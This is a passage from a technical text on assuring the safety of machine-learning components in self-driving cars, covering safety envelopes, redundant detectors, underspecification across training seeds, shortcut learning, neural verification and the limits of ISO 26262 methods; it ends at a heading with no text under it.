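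The results for SMIRK, the simulated emergency brake, give this view some support. Its testers counted some of the boxes the detector drew around real children as false positives, and the car hit a running pedestrian whom the detector had recognised at once. A component's score can therefore be lowered by harmless errors and unaffected by a collision.

A requirement on the whole car can also be incomplete. A car that never moves would meet a requirement not to hit anyone, so the team also needs requirements on ghost braking (braking for obstacles that aren't there) and on reaching the destination.

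### A trained model as a requirement learned from data

Kästner also argues that correctness, the usual standard for a component, doesn't apply to a learned one. His example of ordinary software is a function that returns the day after a given date. The specification determines the right date, so a single wrong one is a bug that testers can find by verification. Developers have no such specification for a model that looks for cancer in scans. They can only ask whether the model is good enough for its purpose, so Kästner regards evaluating it as validation.

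He supports this with a comparison between training and requirements engineering:

1. A requirements engineer interviews users, studies laws and other constraints, and works out a general specification that fits them.
2. A programmer turns the specification into code, which testers can verify.
3. Training also goes from particular cases to a general rule, so it does the requirements engineer's job and not the programmer's.
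4. The programmer's job is left to tools that package the trained model as a running service, usually without much difficulty.

Kästner treats the trained model itself as a specification derived from data. In this comparison, the dataset is like an engineer's interview notes, and asking whether it is representative is like asking whether the engineer talked to everyone affected. Aravantinos and Diehl instead treat the dataset, together with the architecture and learning configuration, as the specification.

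The comparison fails when somebody has to review the result, because a colleague can object to a four-second threshold but not to one of a model's weights. Kästner concedes that this makes a model harder to validate than an ordinary requirement.

He also treats too much as validation. SMIRK's testers had labelled images, so they could verify that the detector met its 93% target. The only question left for validation was whether 93% was enough.

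### A programmed envelope around a learned planner

*Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives designers two options for an AI component. They can ensure that it never makes an error, or add a monitor that detects errors and intervenes before they become catastrophic. The safety envelope that Salay and colleagues suggested follows the second option. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same arrangement for current systems, in which a network proposes a path and an assurance layer checks it.

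Here is a simple invented version:

1. The learned planner proposes a path and a speed for the next few seconds.
2. Programmed software uses radar and lidar to measure the distance d to the nearest obstacle on that path. It doesn't try to find out what the obstacle is.
3. The software calculates the distance the car needs to stop, s = v·t + v²/2a + m, where v is the speed, t the delay before the brakes act, a the deceleration and m a safety margin.
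4. If d is greater than s, the car follows the proposal. Otherwise it brakes at full power.

With a delay of 0.2 seconds, a deceleration of 9 m/s² and a margin of 2 m, s is about 27 m at 70 km/h. Suppose the planner overlooks a pedestrian standing in the lane and proposes to carry on. The car continues until the pedestrian is 27 m away, then brakes hard and stops 2 m short. The hard braking frightens the passengers, and a better planner would have avoided it by slowing down gently much earlier, but the pedestrian is unhurt. The safety requirement is contained in steps 2 to 4, for which engineers can write low-level requirements, and the learned planner only makes the ride better.

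In SMIRK, by contrast, the learned detector can stop the system from braking. An envelope would remove that ability, but it would also bring back the ghost braking that the detector is meant to prevent.

The invented envelope doesn't protect somebody who steps off the kerb 15 m ahead. That person was not in the car's path a moment earlier, and the car would hit them at about 48 km/h. The software could treat everything at the kerb as if it might step out, but the car would then have to slow to 37 km/h when it was 10 m from a lamp post and to 21 km/h at 5 m, and stop 2 m before it. To drive past lamp posts normally, the software has to distinguish them from people, so the part that has to be safe would again include a pedestrian detector.

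Guan and colleagues describe this as a choice about where to draw the boundary. A monitor that is too strict makes the car freeze, and one that is too permissive offers little protection. Frequent emergency braking also risks rear-end collisions. If the monitor acts only after the network has planned a path, it may prevent a crash, but it can also hide how bad the planner is. Developers can include the monitor in training so that the planner learns from it, though this may make the monitor harder to certify. Guan and colleagues therefore want researchers to publish what triggers such a monitor and how often it intervenes, since two cars may have the same collision record even if one relies on its monitor once a year and the other once an hour.

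### Two detectors instead of one

Where the car can't avoid relying on a learned detector, a second detector might catch the first one's mistakes. ISO 26262 lists independent parallel redundancy among its mechanisms for handling errors. The standard makes no recommendation for or against this mechanism at ASIL A and B, recommends it at C and highly recommends it at D. Salay and colleagues propose applying it to pedestrian recognition, using detectors with different models and different training sets. When the detectors disagree, one of them has probably made a mistake.

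The team has to decide what the car does then. Suppose each of two detectors misses 7% of pedestrians and produces a false box in 0.1% of images, and that their errors are independent:

| | Pedestrians missed | Images that trigger false braking |
|---|---|---|
| One detector | 7% | 0.1% |
| Brake if either detector finds a pedestrian | 0.49% | 0.2% |
| Brake only if both do | 13.5% | 0.0001% |

Braking when either detector reports a pedestrian cuts the misses to a fourteenth and doubles the false alarms. The reduction in misses depends heavily on the detectors' misses being independent. Suppose instead that 2% of pedestrians are so hard to see that both detectors always miss them, and that the other misses are independent. Each detector still misses 7% overall, but together they miss about 2.3% instead of 0.49%. A third detector of the same kind would only bring this down to 2.0%. Disagreement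 between the detectors would not give a warning about these pedestrians either, because every detector reports that nobody is there.

The chapter *Safety* lists redundancy as a guard against random mistakes, mainly in hardware. Two copies of the same network would fail on the same images. Training the two networks on different data helps with errors that come from gaps in one of the training sets. It doesn't help if both sets of annotators skipped small figures, or if the low sun is shining into the only camera. A second detector using the same camera would also have no better view of people at the edge of the picture, whom SMIRK's detector often missed. A different kind of sensor would probably help more than a different training set.

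Salay and colleagues don't measure how often differently trained detectors miss the same people. A team that wants credit for a second detector would have to measure this on its own images, because if each detector misses 7% of people, the share missed by both could be anywhere from zero to 7%.

### One network from the camera to the controls

Adding a second pedestrian detector only makes sense if the car already has one. In end-to-end driving, a single network turns sensor data into steering commands or a planned path. Salay and colleagues cite an early example from 2016 in which a network learned to steer directly from raw sensor data, without separate software for finding lanes or planning a path. Such a network has no output for "pedestrian", so a 7% limit would have nothing to apply to. This may not seem to matter if the requirement applies to the whole car anyway.

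Salay and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion in 2017. ISO 26262 assumes that software consists of components in a stable hierarchy, which lets an assessor understand a complex system piece by piece. An end-to-end network might contain parts with distinct functions, but retraining on slightly different data could rearrange them arbitrarily. End-to-end training also sometimes needs exponentially more data than training within a programmed architecture. They therefore recommend that the standard not encourage end-to-end learning, and in their conclusion they recommend more strictly that it allow machine learning only in individual components.

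Later end-to-end systems partly address this. According to Guan and colleagues, many of them keep recognisable intermediate outputs. UniAD, for example, has separate tasks for detection, tracking, mapping and prediction, but its developers train them to serve the final plan. The developers decide what the detection output is for, so it keeps that function after retraining, and a tester can inspect it. However, correct intermediate outputs don't guarantee a safe action, and joint training makes it hard to locate the cause of a failure. Developers accept these drawbacks because improving the detection score of separately built perception software may not help the planner much.

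A test of the whole system can also be misleading. In an open-loop test, the network receives a recorded drive, and testers compare its planned path with the one the human driver took. A network can score well even if it couldn't recover from a small mistake of its own, because the recorded car never follows the network's plan. It can also lose points for planning a different path that is just as safe. A closed-loop test lets the network drive, usually in a simulator, and counts collisions and other failures.

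*Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?* (Dietterich, 2025) describes a test of an end-to-end driving system with a tool called AdvSim. The tool changes the movements of other road users in a recorded scene, simulates the matching lidar data and keeps the change that causes the system the most trouble. Collisions rose by 376%. After retraining with these scenes, the system still collided in 17.7% of cases. Real traffic is much less hostile, so these figures aren't accident rates. But the test found dangerous behaviour and produced data for reducing it, even though nobody had specified what the network should perceive.

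Published safety arguments for end-to-end driving are less developed than the systems themselves. Guan and colleagues, who searched the literature up to June 2026, find that public evidence still consists mostly of benchmark results rather than safety certificates that would support deployment. They excluded proprietary systems with too little published technical detail, so their survey can't show how good companies' internal evidence is. Robotaxi fleets show how a system behaves on real roads, but outsiders can't reproduce the results. Aurora, a developer of autonomous vehicles, has released the structure of claims in its safety case without the evidence behind them (see the chapter *Safety*).

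Researchers are developing ways to organise such arguments. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) breaks safety claims into three tiers, attaches explicit counterarguments and applies the method to the development of an end-to-end vehicle. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) covers networks that combine vision, language and driving actions. A well-organised safety case makes missing evidence easier to find, but somebody still has to supply it. Researchers have built end-to-end systems despite the advice from 2017, but they have not yet publicly resolved the problems that prompted it.

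### What to tell a supplier

Suppose a carmaker orders a pedestrian detector two years before the car is finished. If the only requirement is "The car shall not hit people", the supplier has nothing to build or test the detector against. If the finished car hits someone, the two companies have no agreed way to decide whose part was at fault, and by then changes are expensive.

Component specifications exist partly to solve this problem. Kästner himself explains that they let developers divide the work and rely on one another's components without knowing their internals. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) lists independent development as an advantage of modular systems. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* adds that engineers can update one service without securing the entire system again, but only if that service meets its specification. A carmaker that set requirements only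 for the whole car would have to retest the whole car for every new version of the detector.

Defenders of the system view can answer that engineers should derive component requirements by working back from an acceptable risk for the whole system. In Dietterich's example of a truck on a motorway, the acceptable risk when another vehicle cuts in from the left is one death in 100 million hours. The engineers first choose a strategy, such as keeping a minimum following distance, and then work out how well perception, brakes and steering have to perform.

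This gives the supplier a target, but only for one particular truck. If the carmaker lowers the top speed or adds an envelope, the detector may be allowed to miss more. A supplier with two customers may therefore get two different targets for the same detector. It was reasonable to look for a component requirement, but a team that starts with the component cannot know how well it must perform.

Simulation can provide some of the system-level evidence earlier. Harm is rare in ordinary driving, so Dietterich suggests simulating dangerous situations far more often than they occur, then weighting each harm by P(s)/Q(s), where P(s) is the probability of the situation in real operation and Q(s) is its probability in the simulation. For example, if a pedestrian crosses an unlit road once in 10,000 hours of real driving but once in 10 hours of simulated driving, each simulated collision in that situation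 counts as a thousandth of a collision.

In an example with a runway detector for aircraft, a related method placed 57.2% of its test cases in regions where the detector fails, compared with 0.6% for ordinary random sampling. Engineers therefore saw almost a hundred times as many failures with the same number of simulated cases. The method estimated the probability of failure at 0.58%, in line with the random samples.

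The carmaker could run such simulations before the car exists, with a preliminary detector or a program that imitates one. But it has to estimate P(s) from real traffic, and the detector has to respond to simulated pedestrians as it would to real ones. Confirming on real roads that the risk is as low as one death in 100 million hours would take far more driving than a development schedule allows.

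## Whether a dataset determines what the trained model does

A complete specification rules out every wrong program. If radar code gives no warning of an object four metres away that is closing fast, a reviewer can point to the requirement it violates. If a dataset is to serve as a detector's specification, its images must likewise rule out networks that would behave wrongly on the road. Salay and Czarnecki objected that a finite dataset does not specify what the network should do on most inputs. But training might still produce the same behaviour on those inputs every time.

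### Four rules that fit the same images

Suppose a team's recordings contain two kinds of upright shape, people and posts. Every person stands on a pavement, and every post stands on a traffic island in the road. The team wants the detector to learn the rule "person", but three other rules fit the recordings equally well:

| Rule for answering "pedestrian" | Person on pavement (in the data) | Post in road (in the data) | Person in road (missing) | Post on pavement (missing) |
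|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | yes | no | yes | no |
| Upright shape on pavement | yes | no | no | yes |
| Person on pavement | yes | no | no | no |
| Person anywhere, or post on pavement | yes | no | yes | yes |

All four rules score 100% on the training images, and on the test images if they come from the same recordings. But two of the rules fail to detect a person in the road, whom the emergency brake is meant to protect.

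This team can solve its problem by filming people in the road and posts on the pavement, so that only the first rule fits the data. Covering every combination becomes difficult with more properties. Ten yes-or-no properties give 1,024 combinations. If the data cover 1,000 of them, a rule can give either answer for each of the other 24, so 2²⁴ rules, or about 16.8 million, fit the data perfectly.

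Most of those rules are bizarre, and training may never produce them, because a given architecture learns some rules much more easily than others. Counting the rules therefore doesn't show how much real detectors vary. Measuring that requires training several networks on the same data and comparing them.

### Fifty networks that differ only in the seed

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos, varying only the random seed. They also took BiT, a larger network already trained on a much bigger collection, and trained 30 copies further on ImageNet from that common starting point.

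They then gave the networks two stress tests. ImageNet-C adds corruptions to the ordinary test photos, here at full strength. ObjectNet shows familiar objects in unusual settings and positions. The table gives the average accuracy and, after the ± sign, the standard deviation between copies in percentage points.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photos | 75.9% ± 0.1 | 86.2% ± 0.1 |
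| Pixelated | 19.7% ± 2.4 | 55.5% ± 0.8 |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% ± 0.8 | 46.2% ± 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% ± 0.7 | 51.5% ± 0.8 |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% ± 0.3 | 72.3% ± 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% ± 0.2 | 52.0% ± 0.5 |

The copies scored almost the same on ordinary photos, but their scores varied up to 24 times as much on pixelated ones. Scores on ordinary photos also did little to predict which copies would perform best on corrupted photos, so a team couldn't find those copies by choosing the top scorer on the usual test.

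Average scores hide some of the variation. Two copies of ResNet-50 gave different answers to 16% of the ordinary photos and 51% of the ObjectNet photos. Since they were right about only a quarter of the ObjectNet photos, many of their disagreements on those photos were probably between two wrong answers.

D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification. A training process is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data, which is a problem when those models behave differently elsewhere. They distinguish it from cases in which the wrong rule scores better on the data. For example, a classifier for skin cancer relied heavily on the ink that doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The ink predicted the label, so retrained copies would probably rely on it too. In the pavement example, all four rules score equally well on the data, and the seed may determine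 which one the model learns. If annotators had routinely skipped people in the road, "person on pavement" would score better than "person", and a new seed wouldn't help.

The result for pixelated images is less important than it looks, because all 50 networks did badly on them and no safety engineer would have approved any. The networks differed little on images with changed brightness, which they still got right 61% of the time. A medical experiment in the same paper is closer to an engineer's problem. It used ten networks for detecting diabetic eye disease that differed only in the seed for their final training. Their scores varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test set. A carmaker that changes its camera supplier could have the same problem.

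### Whether newer models still vary

These experiments are now six years old, but newer work finds the same kind of variation. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained pools of 100 small networks on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photos in ten categories. In some pools, the networks differed only in their starting weights; in others, only in the order of the images or only in which neurons were temporarily switched off during training. Average accuracy was about 86% in every pool, with a standard deviation of at most half a percentage point. Yet networks with nearly equal accuracy gave different answers for individual photos, and even when their answers matched, they sometimes relied on different parts of the photo. The measure of disagreement is sensitive, because it counts a photo if any two of the networks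 being compared give different answers.

Other models' average scores hardly change with the seed. *Cracks in Embeddings* (2026) describes four pretrained models for chest X-rays, each fine-tuned (trained further for a particular task) with three additional seeds. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the scores of two models varied by no more than 0.001. The most sensitive model's scores varied by 0.014 and averaged 0.579, although it had scored 0.616 with the original seed. The two stable models give some support to the view that the dataset determines what a model does, but a stable average can hide disagreement on individual images. ResNet-50's average score was also stable on ordinary photos, while pairs of copies disagreed about one photo in six.

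In medical imaging, *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) argues that if two copies of one model can differ significantly, a comparison between single copies of two different models needs stronger evidence than the usual statistics require.

### Shortcuts that the test set rewards

A shortcut feature is a property that predicts the label in the data but isn't what the developers mean by that label, like the pavement in the example or the snow behind the bears. In *ContextShift*, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) tested how much five object detectors depend on the background. They took photos with a single object and replaced everything around it with another natural scene. The number of missed objects rose by 90% to 227%, depending on the detector, while false positives fell. At those rates, a detector that missed 10% of objects in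 the original photos would miss 19% to 33% in the altered ones.

Missing an object is the dangerous kind of error for an emergency brake, and average precision, the usual summary score, can hide an increase in misses. One detector, YOLO26, kept about 93% of its average precision while its misses rose by 159%. Replacing a background may leave traces that confuse a detector, but Zlotnikov and colleagues report the same pattern in unaltered photos of objects in unusual places. Their 30 categories cover vehicles, animals, furniture and outdoor objects, so the exact figures may not apply to pedestrians.

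Some shortcuts are invisible to people. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied the faint traces that cameras and image compression leave in pixels. They compressed the ImageNet photos with 22 different settings, assigned one setting to each category, and varied how many of a category's photos used it. The stronger the link between category and setting, the more the trained networks relied on compression to recognise objects. Accuracy rose on test photos compressed in the same way as the training photos, but fell on the original test photos once the link was strong. Learning a shortcut can therefore make a network look better on held-out data from the same source as its training data.

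The natural link between compression and category in ImageNet is weak, and weak artificial links did no noticeable harm. But a safety team could easily create a strong link by accident. Suppose the team with too few crouching pedestrians in its dataset adds more, filmed with a newer camera. The dataset then passes every check in its written specification, but traces of the new camera predict "crouching pedestrian".

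Pedestrian detectors have weaknesses that don't show in an overall score. According to *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025), detectors trained on CityPersons miss people significantly more often when their legs are aligned or when they are viewed from the side. People waiting at a crossing often stand with their legs aligned. All the detectors had trouble with this stance, so retraining with a different random seed probably wouldn't fix it. They may have learned to use the gap between the legs as a cue, or a narrow outline may be harder to detect.

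### Regions around labelled images

In formal verification, where researchers prove properties of programs mathematically, "data as specification" has an exact meaning. They take an image x with the label y and require the network F to give that label to every image x′ that differs only slightly from x:

if |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i, then F(x′) = y

Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so ε = 0.05 lets every pixel change by up to 5% of the full range. Software called a verifier tries to prove that the model gives the original image's label to every image within these limits. It may instead find a counterexample or run out of time. A successful proof makes the labelled image a real specification for the images around it, which ordinary testing cannot do.

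The same dataset can still produce networks that satisfy this specification to very different degrees. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, changing only the seed. All reached about 99.5% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.057 points. A verifier run on 100 test images per network with ε = 0.007 certified 54.3% of the images on average, but with a standard deviation of 28.9 points.

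Part of this spread comes from the choice of ε. The average was 81.6% at 0.006 and 22.3% at 0.008, so around 0.007 a small difference between networks can determine whether many proofs succeed. An engineer could reasonably verify only the network that will go into the car and ignore the other nine, but the assurance would then come from checking that network, not from the training data. A good result on one set of images also may not carry over to another. When Le and Cao repeated the experiment with pictures of frost on Mars, a network's success on one half of the images was sometimes only weakly related to its success on the other half.

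*Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022) raises a more basic problem: the regions are far too small. The largest ε in a 2021 verification competition was 0.05, and any two MNIST images of the same digit are considerably further apart than that. Even if a verifier certified the region around every training image, those regions would contain none of the test images.

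A faster verifier wouldn't solve this. In one of their examples, a training image of a 1 has a slightly altered version, at a distance of 0.2, that the network mistakes for an 8. The nearest test image is more than 0.2 away, so any region large enough to include it would also include the error. For a pedestrian detector, a region small enough to exclude such errors would cover a photo of somebody with a little noise added, but not a photo of the same person one step further along the pavement.

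### Specifications taken from the network

Geng and colleagues propose defining regions by what happens inside the network. Two images of a 1 may have quite different pixels and still activate nearly the same neurons. The method works like this for one digit:

1. Run all the training images of the digit through the network and record which neurons are active, meaning that their output is positive.
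2. List a neuron as "on" if it is active for at least 99% of the images, and as "off" if it is active for at most 1%. Ignore the others.
3. Treat this list as the digit's activation pattern. An image follows the pattern if every listed neuron is in its listed state.
4. Use a verifier to prove that the network gives the digit's label to every possible image that follows the pattern.

The proof succeeded for the digit 1, and 959 of the 1,135 test images of a 1 follow the pattern, which is the 84% that the researchers report. Across all ten digits, about 78% of the test images follow the pattern of their own digit. Both figures are a large improvement on zero, but more than a fifth of the test images still have no specification.

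The 99% threshold is a compromise. With a 100% threshold, the pattern contains fewer neurons and more than 99% of the 1s follow it, but some inputs follow the patterns of two digits at once. With a 90% threshold, the pattern is so strict that only 11% of the 1s follow it.

In the follow-up *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024) made the patterns less strict while keeping the proof. Their basic algorithm removes one neuron from the list, runs the verifier again, and puts the neuron back if the proof fails. One example uses the region of inputs that belong to the advice "weak left" in ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Regions around three data points covered 4.23% of that region. A pattern learned from the whole region covered 26.36%, and removing unnecessary neurons raised this to 32.43%.

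The method needs many calls to a verifier, which take a lot of computation. For VGG-19, an image classifier from 2014, the researchers could estimate which neurons matter, but they say formally verifying the resulting patterns is impractical. MNIST and ACAS Xu are much easier problems than finding pedestrians in camera images.

But even a perfect verifier wouldn't show that the network is right. The proof for digit 1 shows that the network answers "1" whenever certain neurons are on and others are off, not that the image contains a 1. Geng and colleagues print a test image labelled 7 that follows the verified pattern for 1. They blame the label and say that people find such images ambiguous too. They may be right, but the pattern isn't evidence for this, because the network would answer "1" for any image that follows it, even an obvious 7.

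Suppose a detector has learned to identify pedestrians as upright shapes on pavement. Neurons that respond to pavements are active in all its training images of pedestrians, so they become part of the pattern for "pedestrian". A verifier might then prove that the detector always outputs "pedestrian" when an image follows the pattern, even if the image shows a post. A person in the road doesn't activate the pavement neurons, so the specification doesn't cover that case.

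The pattern could still be useful as a monitor, because the car could slow down whenever an image follows no known pattern. On MNIST, however, roughly one ordinary test image in five would trigger the monitor. The pattern also can't serve as a requirement for the next version of the detector, because it refers to particular neurons, which may respond to something else after retraining. The team would then have to extract a new pattern. By contrast, the four-second rule applies to any program written for the radar.

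### What else narrows the choice

Aravantinos and Diehl's proposal can account for the seed experiments because its learning configuration includes the seed. But this makes an arbitrary number part of the requirement. If seed 41 gives a detector that copes with motion blur and seed 42 gives one that doesn't, nobody could have discovered the difference by reviewing the seeds.

A more useful defence is that developers can deliberately narrow the choice of rules. In the pavement example, they could paste the same people into the road and require the model to give the same answer. This requirement is the kind of invariant that Salay and Czarnecki recommend, and it eliminates two of the wrong rules without new filming.

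A network's architecture can guarantee some constraints regardless of the random seed. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) compares an ordinary network with one that has a symmetry built in, so that what it learns for one orientation carries over to others. Each was trained five times on a robot task, pushing an object. For orientations missing from the training data, the ordinary network's error rose in all five runs, by between 4.5 and 15.2 degrees, while the symmetric network's error never rose by more than 0.3 degrees. This is strong evidence for that one property, but rotation is easy to describe mathematically, and developers have no comparable formula for replacing a pavement with a road.

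Networks generally agree more when they share a starting point. Pairs of BiT copies disagreed on about 6% of the ordinary photos and about 25% of the ObjectNet photos, compared with 16% and 51% for ResNet-50. Some of this is due to BiT's higher accuracy, since two networks that are both right must agree, but on ordinary photos disagreements fell by 60% and errors by only 43%. In *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025), two bird classifiers with the same pretraining but different seeds learned more similar concepts (about 0.89 on the paper's scale) than two with different pretraining (about 0.80). Pretraining doesn't remove the problem, because BiT's copies varied more than ResNet-50's when the contrast changed. Whoever trained the starting model has also partly determined what the final model does.

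Developers can also alter the training images to make shortcuts unreliable. Stojnić and colleagues found that randomly changing colours, blurring images and converting some to greyscale greatly reduced the influence of compression and camera traces. In other experiments, measures against compression shortcuts also reduced sensitivity to traces that the researchers hadn't targeted. A team may therefore not have to list every shortcut in advance, which is the most encouraging finding in this research for the dataset view. Zlotnikov and colleagues recovered part of the lost performance by training detectors on objects in changed surroundings, and these detectors also did better on unaltered photos. However, *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) reports that models for images and text resisted unfamiliar shortcuts better after training on synthetic examples but performed worse overall.

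A team can measure how much its dataset leaves undetermined by training ten copies of its detector with different random seeds and comparing their outputs on unlabelled recordings from the road. If the outputs differ mostly on people in the road, the team knows to film more of those scenes next. But if all ten copies have learned to rely on pavements to detect people, they will all miss people in the road, and the comparison won't reveal the error.

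## Which automotive software-safety methods fail for machine learning

The same dataset can produce detectors that behave differently, so engineers also have to check the trained detector itself. Part 6 of ISO 26262 lists dozens of methods for developing and checking software, but ISO wrote it for software that people program. Salay and colleagues (2017) and Salay and Czarnecki (2018), at the University of Waterloo, reviewed the 2011 edition of Part 6 to find out which of these methods still work for a learned component.

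### Two counts of one list

Salay and colleagues count 75 techniques, and the later report by Salay and Czarnecki lists 83 methods in 16 groups. One of those groups consists of eight coding guidelines, such as following a style guide. Leaving it out gives 75, so it probably accounts for the whole difference.

The 2017 analysis concentrates on the 34 techniques for software units, which are single components such as the radar function or the detector. Going by the groups in the later report, these are four notations for describing a design, ten design principles for source code, eight verification methods, five kinds of test, four ways to choose test cases and three measures of code coverage. Salay and colleagues don't reassess the other 41 techniques, which concern the architecture that connects the units, because they assume that people still program that architecture.

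Engineers can use some of the 34 unit techniques unchanged and adapt others, but about 40%, or roughly 14, make sense only for code. This means that less than a fifth of all 75 techniques don't apply to machine learning, as long as an end-to-end network doesn't replace the architecture too.

The share of inapplicable techniques is still about 40% among those the standard highly recommends. Many highly recommended techniques can be used without changes, but mostly at the lower ASILs, where the hazards are less serious.

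In *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* (2020), Radlak, Szczepankiewicz and colleagues report that the Waterloo researchers found 70% of the highly recommended unit techniques to be usable or adaptable, although the 2017 paper implies about 60%. More importantly, they point out that the analysis doesn't cover how well the techniques catch the failures peculiar to machine learning, so a technique that engineers can apply may still catch none of them.

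### What a specification and a readable model are worth

Salay and Czarnecki blame two obstacles for the loss of methods. The component has no complete specification, and people can't interpret the trained model. To estimate the damage from each, they calculate a score for every ASIL *a*:

S(a) = Σ C(m) · R(m, a) / Σ R(m, a)

Both sums run over all methods *m* of one type, either verification or testing. C(m) is 1 if engineers can still use the method and 0 if they can't. R(m, a) is 2 if the standard highly recommends the method at ASIL *a*, 1 if it recommends it, and 0 if it makes no recommendation.

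The standard's four mechanisms for handling errors make a convenient example, although they belong to neither type. At ASIL D, the standard recommends static recovery (such as repeating a computation) and correcting codes for data, and it highly recommends graceful degradation and independent parallel redundancy. Suppose a carmaker can fit only one detector and so has to do without redundancy. The score is then

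S(D) = (1 + 1 + 2 + 0) / (1 + 1 + 2 + 2) = 4/6 ≈ 0.67

At ASIL C, redundancy has a weight of only 1, and the score is 4/5. At ASILs A and B, it has no weight, so the score is 1. The average over the four ASILs is 0.87.

Salay and Czarnecki report these averages for the methods they set out to assess. "Verification" here means examining the software, for instance by review or analysis, and "testing" means running it.

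| | Verification | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the model | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Specification, but people can't interpret the model | 0.26 | 0.97 |

A small decision tree for recognising pedestrians would belong in the upper row, because nobody has a complete specification for it but a reviewer can read its branches. A network trained to reproduce the formula for braking distance would belong in the lower row. Testers can check any of its outputs against the formula, so nearly all the testing methods still apply, but about three quarters of the review methods do not.

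A deep network for detecting pedestrians fits neither row of the table, because it lacks both a complete specification and a model that people can read. The Waterloo report gives no score for this case, but the table sets an upper limit, because a method that fails when one of the two is missing will also fail when both are. The detector can score at most 0.26 for verification and 0.52 for testing. Its testing score is probably close to that limit, because an uninterpretable model alone rules out only 3% of the testing methods by weight. The score would be much lower only if many testing methods work with either a specification or a readable model but fail when both are missing.

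These scores count a specification as either present or absent, but a team can write partial specifications and performance targets, which make some of the lost methods partly usable again. The weights are also a convention, since a highly recommended method doesn't necessarily find twice as many bugs as a recommended one. The scores therefore measure how much of the standard's list is still usable, which is only loosely related to how safe the detector is.

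### Method by method

The table below applies nine entries from the list to the radar function and the detector. The verdicts mostly follow the two Waterloo analyses, and most of the examples are invented.

| Method | Radar function | Pedestrian detector | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk-through | The programmer takes colleagues through the code | Nobody can follow several million weights | Needs an interpretable model |
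| Inspection | Reviewers search the code for mistakes | Reviewers can only inspect the architecture and training software | Needs adapting |
| Control-flow analysis | A tool traces the orders in which steps can run | Every image goes through the same layers | Fails |
| Coding rules | No variable name has two uses | Weights have no variable names | Fail |
| Requirements-based test | An object closing at 10 m/s triggers an alert at 39 m | Testers can check only what the partial specification covers | Holds in part |
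| Fault injection | Testers corrupt a distance reading | Testers change weights at random | Holds |
| Boundary values | Testers try 39 m and 41 m | Testers try distances on either side of the 80 m limit | Holds in part |
| Back-to-back test | Testers compare the code with an executable design model | No such design model exists | Disputed |
| Statement and branch coverage | Tests must run every line and take every branch | A single image runs practically all the code | Tells engineers almost nothing |

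Machine learning causes the most trouble for methods that depend on people reading the software, such as walk-throughs. A walk-through requires the reviewer to see the program's logic, but it doesn't strictly need a specification. Salay and Czarnecki point out that everybody is an expert on what pedestrians look like, so a reviewer who could see how a pedestrian classifier works could recognise bad logic in it without a specification.

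For *Automotive safety and machine learning* (2018), Henriksson, Borg and Englund asked two safety experts how to adapt such methods. One answer was to inspect the training tools and architecture design instead. Such an inspection can reveal a wrong loss function or a programming error in the training software. But it can't show whether a particular detector is good, because models with the same architecture and training procedure can behave differently, as the copies of ResNet-50 that D'Amour and colleagues trained did.

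Control-flow analysis works for some learned models other than neural networks. For example, a decision tree has branches that a tool can trace, and engineers can apply branch coverage to it directly. Methods said to fail for machine learning often fail only for neural networks.

The coding rules include bans on recursion and hidden data flow, and a limit on the use of pointers. They still apply to the ordinary program that loads the weights and runs the layers, where a bug could make a good network produce wrong outputs. But there are no equivalent rules for the weights, and Salay and Czarnecki found no generally accepted design principles that would serve the same purpose.

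Testing methods apply better to machine learning because most of them treat the component as a black box, but testers still need to know which inputs to choose. The radar function's code has the same boundary as its requirement, whereas the detector's behaviour need not change at 80 m. It may stop recognising people at 60 m if they wear dark clothes.

Testers therefore have to look for the detector's own boundaries. Salay and Czarnecki describe a proposal to run two different autopilots in one vehicle and collect the scenes in which they disagree, because those scenes are likely to be difficult. As with redundant detectors, this method misses any scene that both autopilots get wrong in the same way.

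Fault injection is the easiest of these methods to apply to machine learning. Testers can break connections in a neural network or change its weights at random, then check whether the rest of the car can handle the resulting errors. This shows what happens when the computer's memory fails, but it doesn't reveal flaws in an undamaged network, such as a detector that misses wheelchair users.

Engineers often design a function as an executable model and generate code from it. A back-to-back test compares the two on the same inputs. According to Henriksson and colleagues, the 2017 analysis listed this test as adaptable, but in 2018 Salay and Czarnecki called it inapplicable. A detector has no executable design to compare with. A team that compresses its trained network to fit the car's computer could still compare the versions before and after compression, but this would not reveal errors that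 both versions share, such as failing to detect a child.

Two other rules in Part 6 become harder to satisfy. One requires unit tests to show that the software does what the requirement specifies. Salay and Czarnecki take this to mean that every failure on the test set is serious and needs careful assessment, whatever the ASIL. For SMIRK, the simulated emergency brake, this would mean assessing all 2,972 misses that its testers counted within 80 m.

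The other rule requires the test environment to resemble the one where the software will run. The radar function divides distance by speed the same way in any vehicle, but a detector's accuracy may depend on the camera's position. In *Safely Entering the Deep* (2018), Borg, Englund and colleagues report on six workshops with Swedish companies, including makers of cars and trucks. Participants asked how far they could reuse training data from a car's camera for a truck, whose camera is higher.

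### Neuron coverage as a substitute

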